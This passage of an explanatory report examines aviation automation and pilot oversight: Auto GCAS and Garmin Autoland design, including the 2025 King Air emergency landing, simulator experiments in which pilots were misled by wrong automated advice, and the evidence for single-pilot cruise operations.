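Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. The redesigned software therefore switches MCAS off when they disagree, much as the Air France computers withdrew their protection. A reactor with four channels can lose one and keep its protection working. Losing MCAS matters less than losing Airbus's stall protection, because MCAS acts only at unusually high angles of attack. The comparison also misses errors if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because ice has jammed them at similar angles. MCAS could then act on false data, but only once, and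 the pilot could hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

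## Systems that take over when the pilot cannot act in time

Engineers have built systems for pilots who may be unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere, whereas MCAS worked against pilots who were awake and trying to fly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. Autoland, from the American avionics company Garmin, flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it.

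### Why warnings were not enough

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that these accidents accounted for a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years and were the leading cause of death in its fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force attributed 75% of deaths in the F-16 to these accidents.

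The Air Force tried several warning systems first. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it and pull up, so the systems often gave warnings when pilots were flying low on purpose, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, fixed on another task, disoriented, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. More training did not prevent these accidents, and experienced pilots were no less likely to have them.

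A rough calculation shows how much height a warning costs. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 390 knots, or about 660 feet a second. In a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), one g offsets the aircraft's weight and about four bend its path upwards. The height it loses before levelling out is roughly:

660² × (1 − cos 30°) ÷ (4 × 32.2) ≈ 450 feet

The aircraft loses 330 feet every second until the pull-up begins. A warning that gives the pilot three seconds to react must therefore sound at about 1,440 feet, while an automatic system can start the pull-up at about 450 feet plus a safety margin. A pilot who plans to pull out of a practice attack at 1,000 feet would hear the warning on every run but not trigger the automatic recovery.

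### How Auto GCAS decides

Griffin and colleagues describe a calculation that the system repeats continually:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull-up.
2. It scans a digital terrain map around the path ahead. The scanned area is usually fan-shaped and bends into a turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out in any direction.
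3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the landscape to a simple profile.
4. It lays the predicted recovery path over the profile. If they touch anywhere, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.

The system acts late because its first step tests the recovery path rather than the aircraft's current path. It does nothing as long as a recovery would still clear the ground. A 1980s version used a radar altimeter, which measured the height above the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead.

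The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The ground collision avoidance system stays inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or obstruct the mission, because avoiding those outcomes has higher priority. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the software, gives an example. If the system can't verify an attitude reading, it switches itself off, because a recovery based on a false attitude could pull the aircraft into the ground. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor and had no such check.

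Preventing a crash comes last among the safety system's priorities because pilots turn off automation that keeps interrupting them, and the system cannot protect anyone when it is off.

During an automatic recovery, the flight controls must sometimes cancel the pilot's inputs, presumably because a disoriented pilot may be steering the wrong way. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for certifying the technology on light aircraft, also requires a manual disconnect so that the pilot can stop a false recovery at once.

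### Nuisance activations and lives saved

A nuisance activation occurs when the system works as designed but its action is unnecessary. LeClair and colleagues limit the term to activations that stay harmless if the pilot does nothing. They class an activation as a safety hazard if the pilot has to step in to avoid danger.

Griffin and colleagues, who developed the F-16 system, judged that in flight tests it effectively prevented every type of terrain accident that F-16s had previously had with the landing gear up, without hampering normal operations. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35, say that military versions still produce some nuisance activations, partly because of the demands of combat flying.

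A trial on a light aircraft had a low rate of nuisance activations over 53 flights, but the flights totalled only 61.3 hours. Even if there had been no nuisance activations, the true rate could have been as high as about one every 20 hours (3 ÷ 61.3 per hour, the usual 95% upper limit after zero events), which a private pilot might find intolerable.

Evidence of lives saved is stronger. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was considered the fourth confirmed save, about two years after the Air Force began fitting the system. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, later counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, according to Defence Blog. The FAA VAIL project reports no terrain accidents on the F-16 in more than eight years after installation. Counting a save still requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered unaided, but this is easier because the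 system acts only when almost no time is left.

Light aircraft can't copy the F-16's manoeuvre because their certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. At the same speed and dive angle, a 2 g pull-up loses about four times as much height as one at 5 g. Starting the recovery earlier to make up for this would bring back the nuisance problem. But slower aircraft can turn tightly, so designers add climbing turns to the left and right. LeClair and colleagues found that a choice of escape routes may allow much gentler manoeuvres than engineers had expected.

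### How Garmin Autoland works

Unlike Auto GCAS, which needs to fly for only a few seconds, Autoland has to finish the flight. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 Learjet crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The aircraft lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed. Regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it, according to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

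A passenger or pilot can start Autoland with a button. It also starts automatically when the aircraft's behaviour suggests that nobody is flying:

- The pilot has not touched the controls or instruments for a long time.
- The aircraft has flown erratically, the autopilot has levelled it, and the pilot still has not responded.
- The cabin has lost pressure, the autopilot has descended to an altitude with more breathable air (15,000 feet by default), and nobody has cancelled the descent.

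According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, Autoland waits up to 10 seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic start, so that someone can cancel a mistake. It then transmits a distress code and a mayday call, and flies straight and level for 25 seconds unless terrain is close. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says these 25 seconds give controllers time to move other aircraft away.

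Autoland searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the aircraft's remaining fuel if that is shorter. It ranks the candidates by factors such as runway length, wind, weather and terrain. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach. Autoland gives priority to airports with a control tower and usually avoids the busiest. A synthetic voice then announces "pilot incapacitation", the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. After touchdown, Autoland brakes to a stop on the runway and, on many aircraft, shuts down the engines.

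Autoland cannot follow a controller's instructions or detect other traffic, and it does not respond to TCAS resolution advisories. Because Autoland may not move as advised, TCAS may reverse the advisory it gives the other aircraft. Autoland will also land even if a vehicle is blocking the runway. These limits are tolerable if the alternative is an aircraft with nobody flying it, and controllers can clear the airspace once they hear Autoland's announcement.

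A pilot who recovers can take control back from Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot button or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. Passengers could press either button by accident, so pressing one also brings up a message with instructions for restarting Autoland, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the account of Buffalo River Aviation, which managed the aircraft. According to the company, the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the plane climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. An emergency descent began automatically, then Autoland automatically engaged and selected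 Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

Controllers heard the system's voice message that the pilot was incapacitated, which was false. On the emergency frequency, another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. But the tower controller described the King Air as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

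The company said the conscious crew left Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, active icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. It said the pilots monitored the flight, were ready to take over, and acted under the federal rule that lets a captain depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires.

Because Autoland was "all-or-nothing", the crew could not have both automated flying and normal communication with the tower. According to The Air Current, a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to switch frequencies.

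This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current and King Air Magazine's *He Says, She Says* discussed the flight. The FAA opened an investigation but does not appear to have published any findings. In June 2026 a Garmin spokeswoman told AIN (2026) that the system had performed as expected and that Garmin was learning from the event.

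### Was the crew right to leave it on?

The flight manual supplement for the King Air limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use it too. According to the company, these pilots were not even partially incapacitated, so only the captain's emergency authority could justify their using it. The similar rule for reactor crews applies only if they see no adequate alternative within the licence. The King Air crew had the alternative of cancelling Autoland and flying the aircraft themselves, perhaps with the ordinary autopilot.

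The restriction matters because regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability for Autoland than for the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need duplicate or triplicate equipment. Garmin argued that a flight without a pilot able to fly would probably end in disaster anyway. That argument would be weaker for an airliner with only one pilot, because its designers would have to plan for the loss of that pilot.

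As an invented example, suppose Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100, a flight with no pilot able to fly ends safely 5 times in 100, and a fit crew handles a typical emergency safely 9,999 times in 10,000. Autoland would then save 94 more of every 100 flights with no pilot able to fly, but a fit crew that left it on would be 100 times as likely to crash. Leaving it on makes sense only if the crew's chance of crashing when flying themselves is above 1%. Thin air, ice and mountains could plausibly raise the risk that far, and a crew that has just been through a rapid decompression may not be able to judge how fit they are.

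Pilots who monitor Autoland reduce its risk only if they know what it might get wrong. The manual supplement describes the system only broadly and omits the fact that it will not abandon a landing. A crew who expected Autoland to climb away from a blocked runway could wait too long to take over. The Air Current argues that if the landing had failed, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system.

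One good landing is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of landing safely once. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only this one real activation in October 2026. The argument for leaving Autoland on has to be based on Garmin's tests and the crew's situation rather than on the success of this landing.

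### What each system assumes about the pilot

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted recovery path touches the terrain | A button, or signs that nobody is flying |
| Warning before it acts | Almost no time to respond | Up to 10 seconds after a button press, 2 minutes after an automatic start |
| How the pilot overrides it | Override function | Autopilot button or red disconnect button |
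| Return of control | Automatic, soon after the recovery | Only if the pilot takes it |

Neither system depends on a learned model. Engineers specified each step of the Auto GCAS calculation, and The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic, meaning that it behaves the same way under the same conditions. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) nevertheless classed the Denver landing as an AI incident and repeated the mistaken report that the pilot was incapacitated. Future ground collision systems may use learned models. LeClair and colleagues list models trained on large data sets among the ways such a system could choose its manoeuvre.

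Auto GCAS relies on position, speed and terrain, so when a pilot fails to pull up, it makes the same recovery whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at a target. Autoland has to infer the pilot's condition from the pilot's actions, and it treated the King Air crew's decision not to intervene as a sign that they couldn't. Garmin told The Air Current that it had designed Autoland to work if the pilots could do nothing, and it gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want. A control for reporting that they were conscious and choosing a radio frequency, while Autoland kept flying, would have let the crew correct the false message without losing the help they wanted.

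## Experiments in which pilots received good and bad advice

Unlike autoland, which is meant for a pilot who cannot act, a cockpit assistant that only advises depends on the pilot to act and to tell good advice from bad. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether pilots can tell the difference by giving them some wrong advice in simulators. How often pilots were misled depended partly on the form and timing of the advice.

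### A flight planner with a poor first route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how airline pilots change a route in flight to avoid bad weather. Their 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, which relied on conventional optimisation and not on machine learning:

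- Sketching: the pilot drew a route on a weather map, and the program calculated its time, fuel and best altitudes.
- Routes on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic routes: the program also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

All the pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order. The researchers chose the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, and the program treated the forecast as certain. It first proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together, although a western route was better.

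| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic routes | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In a NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim to base on a comparison of four pilots with one. If both designs were equally likely to mislead pilots, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

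Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic proposal also worked out other routes, so most did not accept it blindly. Several drew a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then went back to the program's route, which was the bad choice, without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

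On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north around a storm. The ten who sketched their routes had to choose one navigation point after another, so they zoomed in on where the route turned back towards the destination. They could then see how close the shortest route passed to the storm, and six of them stayed further away. Of the 20 pilots using the other two versions, 18 took the program's shorter route, often after looking only at the national map. Both choices were reasonable, but the pilots who sketched had given more thought to errors in the forecast.

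Pilots who sketched routes themselves avoided some of the program's errors but were more likely to make their own. On the second flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. On the third flight, one pilot sketched a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route, and another chose the poor eastern route without the program's help.

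A later paper, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, adds results from 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It concludes that a suggestion shown while people are still evaluating the problem affects how they assess the situation and the alternatives.

### A false fire warning

Pilots have less time to respond to a fire warning than to choose a route. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. The alerting system then falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

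Pilots have some reason to act readily on such a warning, because ignoring a real fire is usually worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But checking the other indicators would have taken little time. The pilots may not have checked them, or they may have checked and discounted what they saw. Training pilots to check would help only in the first case.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays for both kinds of automation bias, acting on wrong advice and missing what the automation did not report. The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, which made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever condition they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison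 after the experiment, and it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not appeared. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may therefore sincerely report other signs of fire that were not there. This is a reason to compare pilots' accounts with recorded data in accident investigations and in experiments that ask pilots to explain their decisions.

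### Showing the problem or giving the order

Advice can describe a problem or tell the pilot what to do about it. The difference matters when an aircraft collects ice, because ice can stall either the wing or the tail, and the two stalls require nearly opposite responses. The pilot must lower the nose if the wing stalls, but pull back if the tail stalls, because a tail stall makes the nose drop.

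*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) summarises an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The information was correct 70% of the time. The wider project planned to use neural networks to estimate the effects of ice, but in this experiment the researchers controlled how accurate the information was.

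| Information | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid, correct | 18% |
| Aid, wrong | 89% |

At 70% accuracy, these rates imply that the aid did more harm than good:

0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 39%

If pilots checked a more accurate aid just as carefully, it would have to be right about 83% of the time for them to perform as well as they would without an aid.

The stall rates combine results from both displays. The full paper, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, reports that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A likely reason is that a command gives the pilot no diagnosis to check. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as if the tail were iced.

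Even when pilots received a diagnosis, it was hard to check. In a survey for the same project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

The paper recommends status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest that a command may be better when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall on approach is both urgent and severe, so their rule does not settle which display is better in the situation that the experiment tested. The argument for commands is clearer with TCAS, because it coordinates the crews of both aircraft.

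### Diverting to another airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether a program could help pilots decide without giving them an answer. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers, flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone and had to choose where to divert. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a tablet program:

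- Baseline: a map and a table of airports, with runways, weather, flying time and fuel.
- Recommendations: once an emergency began, the program also ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- Continuous support: the program highlighted possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red throughout the flight, but recommended none.
- Both: highlights in normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency.

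The researchers call this AI, but the program used a hand-tuned scoring formula and no machine learning.

Each pilot faced three emergencies in a fixed order. The first was an engine failure after leaving Geneva. The program's recommendation, Paris Charles de Gaulle, was sound and meant to build trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the program recommended Casablanca. Pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather go to Portugal or back to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI support. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, so the program probably had little influence on the choice.

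In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg, the destination. The program's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting there and the airport was running out of space. The program had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what appeared in the table.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin |
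|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations alone misled significantly more pilots than the baseline did (p = 0.02). The other two versions did not differ significantly from the baseline. These results don't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because if the two were equally misleading, a gap of six to four or wider in favor of continuous support would still arise about 30% of the time.

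Seven of the eight baseline pilots went to Berlin, but none of the eight who had only recommendations did. The program had left Berlin off its list because the weather there was slightly worse. The researchers did not test this difference, and a comparison chosen after seeing the results calls for some caution, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Recommending up to three airports instead of one gave the pilots little protection because a good airport was missing from the list. Layton and colleagues had warned thirty years earlier that people might fixate on the options a computer offers and overlook a better one.

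Continuous support also influenced the pilots. The program marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, although many pilots thought them harmless. One said the red made him look at Hanover instead. Such highlights resemble a status display, but someone chooses which facts get a warning colour, and that choice can steer a pilot almost like a recommendation.

The effect on speed varied between emergencies. After the engine failure, pilots with both kinds of support decided about two minutes faster than those with the baseline. In the medical emergency, they were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, a difference Zhang and colleagues call significant by a looser standard than usual (p = 0.07). They plausibly explain that many pilots with continuous support had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots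 with recommendations alone first had to check an unfamiliar suggestion.

This preparation was less useful in the other emergencies. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, during which the aircraft flew on. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but then they had time to spare and needed an airport convenient for the passengers. Decision times in the Hamburg case did not differ significantly between versions.

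Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline provided. Seventeen favoured recommendations and 11 opposed them. Few asked how the program ranked airports, but more wanted to know what its numbers covered, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve.

Some pilots changed the ranking criteria until their preferred airport came out on top, and took this as confirmation. The result was weak evidence for their choice, because they had adjusted the criteria to produce it. One pilot made better use of the feature by reconsidering his choice when he could not get his airport to the top.

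### AIR-DA and HAIKU

Newer projects are testing assistants that do more than rank airports. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes AIR-DA, an AI assistant that Collins Aerospace developed with Boeing in the EU-funded JARVIS project. The German Aerospace Centre tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025.

The pilots flew three situations, each once with AIR-DA and once without:

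1. During taxiing and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio conversation with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances.
2. In cruise, it supported the pilots' awareness of the situation and their decisions.
3. Before landing, it helped them prepare for the arrival.

The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, and studied their workload and awareness. Afterwards they asked the pilots about their trust in the assistant. One aim was to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, though the CORDIS article does not include what the researchers told the pilots about it. The article contains no findings because the team was still analysing the data when it was published.

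The article also doesn't mention any situation in which AIR-DA gave wrong advice. A trial without wrong advice can show whether pilots find an assistant useful, but not whether they trust it too much, because it can't test whether they stop trusting the assistant when it is wrong.

HAIKU, another EU-funded project, built the prototypes for startled pilots and for diversions. The main result of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* is a list of 165 design requirements, which the paper applies to these two prototypes and one for control towers. The paper reports that the list works for designs at different stages and that the design teams found it acceptable. This is evidence about a design method and does not show that pilots make better decisions with the assistants.

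The earlier experiments suggest testing whether startled pilots notice when the startle assistant points to the wrong instruments. Like a status display, this assistant leaves the pilot to choose the response, but a startled pilot would have difficulty spotting its error. The experiments also suggest testing whether negotiating with the diversion assistant leads crews to change a poor plan or only to get the assistant's agreement to it.

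### Before or after the pilot's own judgement

Several pilots in the diversion experiment suggested that the program show its recommendation only after they had chosen an airport. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet at first so that the first officer does not simply agree. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments, mostly on simple tasks with non-experts, in which such a delay reduced overreliance. But users disliked the delay, and it leaves them without help while they are deciding.

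Giving pilots the facts early and a recommendation late is a sensible design to try, but the experiments with pilots give it only modest support. Layton's second version proposed a route only when the pilot asked, often after a look at the weather. Three of its ten users still chose the poor route, compared with four when proposals were automatic. In the Hamburg case, adding support before the recommendation reduced the number misled from six of eight to three, but a gap like that could occur by chance about 16% of the time.

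The studies also suggest different causes of error, which need different remedies. Nearly all the pilots who received the false fire message acted on it even though they had other indicators to consult. A delay or a compulsory check might help in such cases. Layton's pilots examined alternatives to the eastern route but judged them more strictly than the program's proposal. More checking of the same kind would not have helped them, but a display showing the best eastern and western routes side by side, with the risks of each if the forecast was wrong, might have helped.

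Another option is to show the machine's confidence. In research that Zhang and colleagues review, this has repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on a machine, whereas explanations often made them trust it blindly. The confidence figures have to be accurate, however, so advice marked as 90% certain should be right nine times in ten.

Even a correctly calculated figure would probably not have helped in the Hamburg case. The program had no traffic data, so Hanover would have scored well on everything the program could measure. The words "traffic not considered" beside the recommendation might have helped more. The pilots had been told about this limit in their briefing, but six of the eight who received only recommendations did not think of traffic when they needed to.

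### Why one session can mislead

All these experiments were short. Layton's pilots took part for three hours, half of which was training, and Zhang's for about 90 minutes. An airline pilot might use an assistant for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the advice.

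They separate four effects, which an invented example with pilots can illustrate:

| Pilots (invented numbers) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 88% |
| Using it after a year | 84% |
| Without it, after a year of use | 74% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the assistant, is a loss of 4, so the global effect, the sum of the two, is a gain of 4. The skilling effect is a loss of 6, because pilots who have relied on the assistant do worse without it than pilots who never had it. A one-session trial would measure only the immediate effect.

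With experience, pilots may also learn where an assistant is weak and rely on it more selectively. If it often gives unnecessary warnings, they may start to ignore it, as some may do with TCAS. Bad advice was also far more common in the simulators than it should be in service. The advice was wrong on 30% of the icing approaches and poor in one of Zhang's three emergencies. Errors every few minutes give pilots a reason to stay alert that they may not have after seeing hundreds of correct recommendations. Short trials could therefore underestimate overreliance as easily as overestimate it.

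In the AIR-DA trial, as at Halden, the same people worked in every condition, so what they learned in one run could affect the next. Varying the order of conditions between pilots balances out simple practice effects, but not every change in how pilots use the advice.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Airlines could do something similar in their pilots' regular simulator sessions, with occasional wrong advice and some sessions without the assistant. This would take months and many more pilots than the eight or ten per group in these experiments. Some pilots would also have to work without an assistant they had come to depend on, which is safer in a simulator than in flight.

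## Proposals for one-pilot flight and for reactors with fewer or remote operators

Aircraft makers want to let one pilot fly an airliner for part of a long flight, and some reactor designers want smaller or remote crews. Either change removes someone who checks both the first operator and the machine. In Zhang's diversion experiment, for example, each pilot flew alone, so no second pilot could point out that other flights were filling up Hanover airport.

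The value of that check depends on how independently the second person thinks. Suppose a machine gives wrong advice once in every 1,000 uses, and an operator working alone accepts half of that wrong advice. One use in 2,000 then ends in an error. A colleague who catches half of what the operator misses reduces this to one in 4,000, but a colleague who makes the same misjudgement does not reduce it at all. At Beznau, people other than the supervisor caught two of the procedure software's three mistakes, but at Three Mile Island, Zewe misread the plant in the same way as Frederick.

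### One pilot at the controls in cruise

According to EASA's summary, European rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in all jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that two can fly while the others sleep. Under the proposal for "extended minimum-crew operations", an airline could carry only two pilots on such a flight, and one would fly alone in cruise while the other rested. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

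Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot aboard for the whole flight. There would be no colleague to wake, so ground staff or an automatic landing system would have to take over if the pilot collapsed.

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of one-pilot cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that its new technology would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reports that the industry also hoped to ease a labour shortage, and that the proposal would bar pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. The makers can also point out that cruise is the quietest part of a flight and that pilots already spend short periods alone while a colleague uses the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes.

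Pilots' unions have campaigned against one-pilot flight for years, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined them. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Jason Ambrosi, president of the American pilots' union ALPA, who argued that a second pilot catches the first one's mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can fly the aircraft if the first collapses. Sara Nelson, who chairs the federation's aviation section, called the proposal cost-cutting. The European Cockpit Association warns that safety tends to suffer when economic gain becomes the main goal.

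Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so we can't judge the proposals by either side's motives. But Ambrosi's three functions are specific enough to test.

### What lone pilots did in the simulator

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether one-pilot cruise could be as safe as flying with two. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined how each situation a crew may meet, from a radio call to an engine failure, would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

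*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In one, a passenger's vague illness turned into a heart attack off Portugal when strong crosswinds had closed Lisbon airport. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems one after the other. The captain had left the simulator, and the remaining pilot, usually a first officer, had to decide when to call for help. The captain returned about two minutes after the call. Until 15 minutes after the call, the procedure allowed the captain only to watch and catch up, as if recovering from sleep.

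In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain to resume duty. In four of those eight, the crew later corrected the choice of airport. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing it was closed, and caught the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain. So a second pilot can be useful simply because the first has to explain the plan.

These results support Ambrosi's point about checking, but they do not measure how much it helps. The researchers ran no comparison with both pilots present from the start, and captains made mistakes too. One captain chose Lisbon after returning to his seat. In the hydraulic scenario, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation and flew about an hour further, to London, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether those crews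 had done so on purpose.

Waiting for the captain could also mean flying away from nearby airports. One first officer left airports in Britain behind and flew on towards Iceland until the captain could resume duty. An airliner at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes.

In 11 of the 18 runs, captains broke the 15-minute rule by acting or joining in decisions too early, although they had not been asleep and knew that the rule was part of the procedure. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain responsible for the flight will find it hard to sit and watch an emergency. A safety argument that relies on such a rule is therefore weak.

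In September 2026 the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA's head has since supported looking for another way to allow such flights.

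The evidence on workload favours the makers more. When alone in the medical scenario, the pilots rated their mental effort at a median of 3 out of 10. All nine switched off the correct pumps after the hydraulic failures, but three rated their mental effort during that scenario between 8 and 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. The autopilot worked throughout, and pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

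### A pilot who is ill, drowsy or has just woken

A second pilot can see sweating, closed eyes or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong. Rutten, Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacity. Pilots would probably not accept sensors attached to the body, eye-tracking cameras may fail in some light or with sunglasses, and other methods detect incapacity more slowly.

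| How others learn that the pilot is incapacitated | Delay |
|---|---|
| A colleague in the next seat notices | 30 seconds to 4 minutes, averaging 90 seconds, in a 1971 simulation |
| Cabin crew look in every 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes, or 7.5 on average |
| Software spots an illogical input | Until the pilot's next input, which may be a long time in cruise |

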